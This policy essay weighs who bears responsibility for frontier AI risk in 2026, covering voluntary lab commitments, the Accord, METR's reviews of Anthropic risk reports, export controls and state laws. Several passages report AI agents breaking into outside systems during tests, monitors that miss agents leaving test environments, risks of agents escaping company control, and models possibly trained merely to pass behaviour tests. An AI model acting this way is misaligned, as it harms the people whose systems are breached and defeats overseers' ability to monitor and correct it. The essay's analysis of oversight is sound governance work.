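The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June of that year, already divides responsibility between states and companies much like the proposal for AI does. States must protect people within their territory or jurisdiction against human rights abuse by others, including companies. Companies should avoid infringing human rights and deal with any harm in which they are involved. The document also covers remedies for victims.

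The state's duty is a standard of conduct. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it can breach its duty by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse. A company's responsibility applies wherever it operates and goes beyond obeying local law. The company should assess what harm it might do, act on the findings, track whether its measures work, and report on them. If it contributes to harm alongside others, it should stop contributing and use whatever influence it has over them.

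Under the Principles, a company is responsible whether or not the state fulfills its duty, and the company's responsibility does not reduce that duty. A lab therefore could not excuse skipping a test by saying that no law required it, and a government could not stop inspecting a lab just because the lab had a good record.

Home governments get a smaller role than proponents might hope. In the earlier hospital example, the patient's own state has the clearest duty to protect her. According to the commentary on the Principles, human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate what their companies do abroad. The commentary gives policy reasons for home states to set clear expectations, especially where the state supports the business. It gives home states a larger role in war zones, where the local government may have lost control.

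Proponents could extend this by arguing that a country unable to examine a frontier model is somewhat like a government that has lost control of its territory, and needs the home state's help. They could also argue that a lab training a model in California is acting on US territory, wherever the damage later occurs. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they go beyond the text, which in any case creates no new obligations in international law.

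The Principles also cover only human rights. They would apply to the theft of medical records, because privacy is a human right, but probably not to the theft of Hugging Face's private code.

### A survey of 272 experts

People who study AI risk tend to divide responsibility in much the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees everyone's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Panel members can clear up misunderstandings or change their minds, with less pressure to defer to a famous colleague. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 ratings.

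For each risk, the panel scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did on most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI mostly received scores of 2 or 3, although the panel considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. The developers' scores met Saeri and colleagues' standard for consensus on most risks, with at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it.

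One panel member wrote that developers decide the design and default settings, which shape everything the model produces. Another held governance actors even more responsible than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job. The panel gave comparatively low scores to companies that supply computing power and data. This is a little surprising, because the owner of a data centre could halt a training run, so the panel must have considered more than the power to intervene.

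This is better evidence for holding labs responsible than for holding home governments responsible. Saeri and colleagues put all governance actors in one category, so an expert who wanted the US government to act and one who wanted the EU to act could both have given it a 5. They also defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one score covering all three. A 5 for developers could therefore mean that they ought to act, that they are able to, or that they cause the harm, three claims that Miller wanted to keep separate.

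The panel was also geographically unbalanced. Of the members whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, and two people were from Africa. People who live far from any lab might have answered differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction. The last round also closed before any of the break-ins of 2026. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about responsibility to be largely about values, which more data would not settle, and even a large majority of experts can be wrong about who is responsible.

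### Is the best available arrangement good enough?

Even if only labs and home governments can act soon, their efforts may still fall short. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to assume that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For five of the 24 risks, the panel still put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10%. The five included dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

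These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and each panel member may have imagined a different set of measures. But even a 2% chance of a million deaths would be a large risk to accept just because nothing better was available.

Another objection is that the arrangement is unfair, since a Kenyan may bear some of the risk from a model trained in California without having any say in whether the lab takes it. Miller argues that fairness matters in practice because states that nobody can force to comply are unlikely to do so unless they think the terms are fair, and governments have trouble persuading their own people to make sacrifices for an unfair deal. His climate proposal does give duties to states, but within an international agreement that sets an overall limit and monitors progress towards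 it. The interim arrangement for AI has no such agreement and leaves each government to decide what to do at home, so Miller's argument for starting with states only partly supports it.

Proponents reply that they are asking only who should act first while there is no agreement. They can think labs and home governments should act first without thinking this fair or sufficient. In their view, leaving the duties unassigned would be worse, and everyone else still has residual duties. Proponents can add that the burden falls mainly on companies that profit from the risk and on governments that benefit from those companies. Miller worries about making polluters pay for climate change partly because many of the people behind historic emissions are dead. That worry hardly applies here, because the labs that trained today's models are still in business.

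This is a fairly good answer to the objection that the burden falls on the wrong people, but it doesn't give the Kenyan a say. A proponent who takes that seriously would have to add something, such as a duty to warn foreign governments or a right for them to take part in pre-release testing. Whether national duties also make a treaty more likely is a separate dispute.

### Control and trust

Labs control their models, which is a reason to hold them responsible but not to trust them. ARI argues that those who might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. ARI says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the previous two years. The underlying problem is moral hazard, in which one party takes the risk and others bear much of the loss. A lab that slows down to make its models safer bears all the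 losses from the delay, which are larger when rivals are racing it, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that the problem remains even when a lab behaves well. The company gave up revenue to keep a powerful hacking tool from the general public, largely as a responsible lab should, but it also decided alone which firms and institutions would get the tool first.

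Governments may not deserve much more trust. A government that can stop a dangerous release within days can just as easily punish a lab it dislikes or approve a model it wants for its own purposes. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting models, partly so that the consequences for a lab don't depend on political whims.

Proponents reply that responsibility is a burden, and that people often impose burdens on those they distrust. A factory has to treat its waste because the neighbours do not expect the owner to do it unprompted. If labs and governments share the responsibility, the labs can contribute their expertise while the government sets the standards and checks whether the labs meet them. ARI would have the government do the checking at first, since there is no real market yet for external auditors. Approved private firms could gradually take over, with the government keeping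 the power to step in.

That would deal reasonably well with untrustworthy labs, but it was still a plan in the summer of 2026. ARI found no law or proposal that required a lab's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An untrustworthy government is harder to deal with, because proponents have to rely on its courts, legislature and press, and these vary widely between the countries where labs are based.

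### Waiting for the other

The case for naming labs and home governments began with the worry that nobody carries out a duty that everyone shares. A duty shared by only two parties can also be neglected. Miller cites studies finding that someone who collapses in the street is more likely to get help from a single passer-by than from six. Bystanders take each other's inaction as a sign that the problem is minor and that they aren't expected to help. Perhaps most importantly, nobody in particular gets the blame if the victim dies.

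If officials hear nothing from a lab, they may assume that its tests went well, while the lab may take the officials' silence to mean that its safeguards are acceptable. Saeri and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which labs under competitive pressure push for weaker regulation or offer self-regulation in its place. The labs' safeguards and government oversight would then weaken together, although each was supposed to make up for the other's failures.

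Miller mentions two remedies: an authority who assigns tasks, like a police officer telling particular bystanders what to do, and a shared norm that identifies who should take the lead. Proponents can say that a lab and its home government are much better placed than bystanders because they already have the authority they need, since the government can give the lab orders. The Guiding Principles also supply part of a norm, since neither side may use the other's failure as an excuse.

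The reply is convincing only if the government uses its authority beforehand. For example, it could require a lab to tell the victim and a regulator within a day of confirming a break-in, and require the regulator to tell the victim if the lab has not. OpenAI emailed Australia 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach. A one-day deadline would have given US officials a reason to ask about the delay.

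This reply does not work between governments, because none of them has a police officer's authority over the others. Google DeepMind, for example, has two possible home governments, the British and the American. Miller saw the same problem in humanitarian intervention, where several states could step in and each hopes another will. Of his solutions, only a norm about who leads is still available, and the two governments could agree on one for a single lab without waiting for a general AI treaty.

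## What have the labs promised, and who checks?

Well before the break-ins of 2026, labs had begun to accept duties that no law required. They made one set of promises at the White House in 2023 and another at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In September 2026, five of them and the chip maker Nvidia signed the Accord. Each time, the companies kept most of the control over who would check on them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

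The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration that July. The promises include having their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and publishing reports on what each major model can and cannot do. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. The administration called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

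Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. At first, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have signed and had to do very little. In September 2023 the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each of the 16 companies got a point for every indicator it had met, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

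A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may have guarded its weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief. Some of the 11 hardly train models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores therefore reflect what outsiders could confirm more than what companies did. They are still a poor result, because nobody else was checking and the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises.

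Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be precise about what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role in the industry, and allow the public to verify them, for example through a progress report after six months. They also want such reports to show what a company changed because of its promise. The scores cannot show this, because a lab that would have tested its models anyway gets the same points as one that started testing because it had signed.

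The companies went further in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. No other promise in the three sets would require a lab to give up as much. The UK government presented the agreement as a world first, with 16 signatories that included Zhipu.ai from China and companies from the United Arab Emirates.

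The signatories also agreed to share information too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. They defined a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. This definition is simpler than one based on who could order a lab to stop, but it excludes Britain for Google DeepMind because the lab's parent company, which signed the commitments, is headquartered in the United States.

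### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The details differ between labs, but the Seoul text sets out a common sequence. For biological weapons, it might run as follows:

1. The lab sets a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to guide someone with a biology degree, but no weapons experience, through making a dangerous virus.
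2. The lab tests whether a new model has reached the threshold or is getting close. It might compare how far volunteers get in planning the work with the model and without it.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the lab adds the safeguards it listed in advance, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the weights.
4. The lab estimates the risk that remains and decides whether to release the model, restrict it, or stop developing it.

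This sequence helps because the lab commits itself early. It is easier to agree that an ability would be too dangerous to release when no finished model has it and no launch date depends on the answer. OpenAI appears to have followed this kind of plan when it decided to slow down Astra.

Reaching a threshold can also require a lab to make a written case that its models are safe. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a practice report on the risk that the models it had deployed by that summer would act against its intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

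However, the lab controls every step. It chooses the threshold, and under the Seoul text it takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate". It also designs the test, whose results can be misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that labs report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

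The lab can also rewrite the plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, opens with the changes to the company's framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for two of the most serious risks, automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. Revision can help, because a threshold written two years ago may fit today's models badly. But outsiders have to trust that the lab did not change a threshold because a model was about to cross it. The Seoul signatories agreed only to announce such changes and give their reasons. Some frameworks also let a lab relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without any.

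### What the Accord contains

Trump published the Accord on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The "super intelligence" in the title is only the administration's new official term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the same document under another title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which signed earlier commitments in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

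The Accord is a page long. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it states that companies which train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of controls and audits. But a later sentence commits the six companies to doing so whether or not any law requires it. The signatories add that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They agreed to no penalty, named nobody to enforce the Accord and did not promise to publish any findings. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

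For two months the Accord also had no dates. On 3 December, the six companies met the White House's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table shows how each of the four layers works. The company presumably pays for all of them, since it employs the staff, hires the auditor and pays its own directors.

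| Layer | Who appoints it | Who reads the findings | What follows a failure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Internal review team and board committee | The review team has the problem fixed | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal review team | The company | Board committee | The committee has the problem fixed | 31 December 2026 |
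| External auditor | The company | Board committee | The committee has the problem fixed | Hired by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | The company's board | Nobody that the Accord names | Nothing that the Accord specifies | Companies "aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The internal controls are meant to show what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intended, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, a requirement Mascellino connects to the year's incidents. An important improvement on the 2023 promises is that these controls apply during training. The 2023 testing promise applied to major public releases, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

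The internal review team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes those that don't. Such a team might have helped OpenAI in June, when the alarm worked but the staff let the test continue. But executives can overrule their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The signatories agreed to "empower" their review teams, but the Accord doesn't specify any powers, such as the authority to halt a training run.

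The external auditor is the only one of the four not employed by the lab. The lab still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, but the law sets out who may audit finances, what standards they apply and what a listed company must publish. Under the Accord, the labs will write the standards, and the minimum standards are due a month after the date for hiring the auditor. An auditor who starts promptly may therefore have only the lab's own drafts to measure it against. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover, and that the labs have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards.

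The board committee receives all the reports, and it matters more than the other layers because directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. The Accord therefore does create accountability within the company, though how much depends on the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace committee members who oppose him. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold the January meeting.

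Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor stages 30 break-ins by an AI agent and finds that the lab's monitors miss ten of them. The auditor tells the board committee, which must make sure the lab repairs the monitors. The chief executive replies that a full repair would delay a launch by two months. The committee can insist on the full repair or settle for a quicker, partial one. Under the Accord, nobody outside the company has to learn about the ten misses or the committee's choice. The auditor could resign in protest, but a confidentiality clause in its contract might keep it from explaining why.

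### The White House task force

On the day of the signing, Trump was also planning a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Five days later he announced the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In October the SI Force told labs to report incidents, with the warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

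The SI Force is the closest thing the Accord has to an outside supervisor. Without the December meeting, the companies' four promises would still have no dates. But the SI Force obtained those dates by agreement, and there is none for sending the government an auditor's findings.

Faisal reports that the SI Force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This may save time, but the group's membership does not match the list of signatories. When Wang and colleagues did their scoring, its members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. That list includes two companies that have not signed the Accord and leaves out Nvidia and xAI. An industry group also has an interest in making its members look good. If the SI Force hears about a problem mainly through the group, it may hear a version that several companies have agreed on.

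### METR's reviews of Anthropic

None of the audits under the Accord had a completion date when Stan listed the deadlines on 6 December. METR, one of the two organisations that examined the Hugging Face break-in, has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its work gives some idea of what an outside check can do.

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals their makers did not intend. It rated this risk as low, up from very low in its previous report. It argued, among other things, that its models probably could not do serious harm without anyone noticing, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

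Anthropic asked METR for an outside opinion. METR's best guess, given in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk was indeed low. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and put less weight on the safeguards and on Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

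METR agreed with the "low" rating because the model can't do much harm. That reason will not last, since Anthropic is working on its next model, which may not be safe in the same way. METR's reason is the most important part of the review, and a reader who saw only that it agreed would miss it.

METR also told the public that its reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its report, so it's hard to see how anyone without inside access could have discovered it.

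The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, though, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the lab's comments and kept its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the publication of a review this critical. But outsiders might never learn of a review that a lab vetoed, so the published reviews could be more favorable, on average, than all the reviews that labs commission.

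The terms had improved by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had crossed the lab's own early warning threshold. The threshold is not clear enough for a safety framework if a reviewer with that much access can only call a crossing plausible.

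An outside review can also change what a lab tells the public. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of an earlier review of Anthropic's case on automated research, because it expected the lab to revise its public report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered for a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape the companies' control. The pilot took place before the worst of the break-ins.

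### Can an invited auditor be independent?

In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

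Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

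The complaint about social ties seems fair in principle, though METR's conduct counts somewhat against it. A reviewer eager to please its friends would be unlikely to call their report far from adequate, as METR did. But Anthropic did not lose a product over the October review. Nobody knows how METR, or any other auditor, would behave if its findings could delay a launch worth billions.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and a signatory of the Accord can presumably decline to renew an auditor's contract. Even an honest auditor may therefore object only to the largest problems because she wants to be rehired. The Accord lacks two provisions that could remedy this. One would have somebody other than the lab, such as a public agency, choose the auditor and pay her from a fee on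 all labs. The other would let her take serious findings to the government without the lab's permission.

Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature, and would be even if every auditor were independent. An accountant can check a company's books because companies keep them in a standard form and accountants agree on how to check them. Labs do not make standard claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra still thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role. She thinks labs should publish their evidence about risk, because good standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on judgments they cannot examine.

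If Cotra is right, the lack of any duty to publish may do more damage than the lack of a penalty. Six auditors who report to six boards will each learn something about how to test a lab's controls. Unless they can publish it, neither the other auditors nor the officials who may one day have to write a law will benefit.

### Defenders and critics

Supporters of the Accord see it as companies taking on a duty that belongs to them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Huang argued that safety doesn't conflict with innovation because it is how companies earn trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg, speaking at the White House, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*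 (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Voluntary promises do have advantages over law. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise, concentrate on something other than their legal risk, and use one approach in countries with different legal systems. Promises can also be made faster than Congress usually passes laws. The companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

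The argument about public confidence is weaker, because an audit gives people little reason for confidence if they can't see the results. Given the signatories' own aim, leaving out publication was a mistake, but they could correct it without a new law. Each company could publish a summary of its auditor's findings, with security details removed, much as Anthropic allowed METR to do.

Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, wrote his case against self-regulation before the Accord was signed, but his argument still applies. He wants to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether a lab's controls are "operating as intended", but the lab decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a lab decides that its monitors need to catch only half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment. If the monitors catch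 half, an auditor could truthfully confirm that they are operating as intended. Wheeler would not let the lab decide whether half is enough, but none of the four layers takes that decision away from the lab.

A defender could reply that the public's standards can come later, once labs and auditors have learned what works. The clause about laws and regulations leaves room for that, and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". But in 2023 the White House also described voluntary promises as a step towards binding ones, and the next document the companies signed there, three years and many more capable models later, was still voluntary.

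## What can the United States government require of its labs?

A lab can go back on a voluntary promise without breaking any law. To bind its labs, the US government needs legal powers, and Congress has given it none designed for frontier AI. The administration has instead asked labs to cooperate through an executive order and, in one case, used export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Three states have passed their own laws, and several proposals in Congress would create a federal one.

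### The executive order

Trump nearly didn't sign the order. He had planned to sign it on 21 May 2026 with technology executives in the room, but cancelled the event. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, phoned him to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so they had an interest in the outcome. Newsday quotes Trump's explanation that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

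Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the shelved draft about as modest as a federal intervention in frontier AI could be, because it was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. Its commentary concluded that voluntary review was the most this administration would accept.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a review within 60 days. It was to work roughly like this:

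1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing counts.
3. If it does, the lab can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
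4. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

Early access lets partners such as banks use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before criminals have the same tool.

The review covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not qualify. A lab can also decline at every step, because the order does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval.

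### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a binding requirement on Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos or Fable models, including foreign staff at its offices in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

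According to public reporting cited by the law firm Mayer Brown, a US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails and could access the hacking abilities they were meant to block. Experts disagreed about how serious this was. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable and found no risk that other public models did not already pose. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. Both could be right, since Stamos was assessing whether Fable added to the danger from models already on sale.

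The legal basis was weaker. When an engineer in Toronto uses Fable, the model's weights stay on a server and she sees only text. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software is not an export, and it published three advisory opinions to that effect between 2009 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia.

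Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access may give away some of the technology through distillation, where a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But a skilled engineer can similarly sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, and the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access an export for AI models but not for other software.

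A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later the Commerce Department let trusted partners use Mythos, but Fable, which Anthropic had presented as safer, stayed offline. That order looks backwards, though the government may have reasoned that only a few vetted organisations would use Mythos, while anybody could use Fable. The government dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

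The episode is strong evidence that a home government can stop a lab quickly. One letter removed two models from use worldwide, which no foreign government could easily have done. It is weaker evidence that the government can rely on this power, because a court might have struck the letter down, and a lab more willing to contest it might have waited for a ruling before complying.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

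On the day the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to the roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI was complying with a request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government had shut down a competitor's best products two weeks earlier, which probably made the request harder to refuse. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

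The practice continued into the summer. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both labs. Early in August, the leading labs met officials to settle the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as an attempt to end the confusion. The administration finalised the framework that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September.

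The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

The government has decent reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. A lab that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them on purpose, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which abilities worry the NSA. But publishing the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a lab can appeal, would not help an attacker. Smaller labs that were not at the August meeting especially need this information, because they may not find out that the framework covers them until they are ready to launch.

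The framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. TechCentral.ie suggests that the aim is to keep the United States competitive with China. It quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as saying that a voluntary framework limited to closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. The exemption is odd as a security measure, because a lab can switch off a closed model if officials discover a problem later but cannot recall an open one.

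Trump called in September for "tremendous self-policing", but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The part about unspecified criteria is well supported, because the criteria are classified or unpublished. That secrecy also makes "regularly" harder to check. The public record contains the restrictions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, and the administration may have made other requests that nobody disclosed. The White House described the June order as a process for labs to share models voluntarily.

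Trump and ARI may both be roughly right. The government steps in forcefully when it thinks a model could help someone hack American computers, and it leaves nearly everything else to the labs. It mostly left the break-ins of 2026 to them, because there was no release for officials to delay.

### Who does the testing?

The June order gives an intelligence agency the leading role in measuring hacking ability. The civilian testing body, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in poor shape. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation from November, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year,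 about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

That sum has to pay for specialists whom the labs would also like to hire, and it is far less than the labs can spend on a single training run. With so little money, the centre probably has to depend on the labs for access, computing power and explanations of what their models are doing, which limits how well it could contradict them.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others think being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The loss of public reports matters more than either possibility, because outsiders who could read them might notice interference.

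British testers might have supplied a second opinion, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report. The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. That priority is defensible for a government whose first duty is to its own citizens, but it meant that the British public laboratory had to wait for its less well-funded US counterpart.

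### The state laws

The clearest legal duties on US labs come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's closely similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A third state has also enacted a law that requires safety frameworks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same group |
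| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks and requires an anonymous internal channel | No separate protection in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

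Under SB 53, a lab that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it has broken California law, and the state's attorney general can sue it. Under the Accord, the same lab would answer only to its own board committee. California also requires large labs to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which a review tied to public releases would miss.

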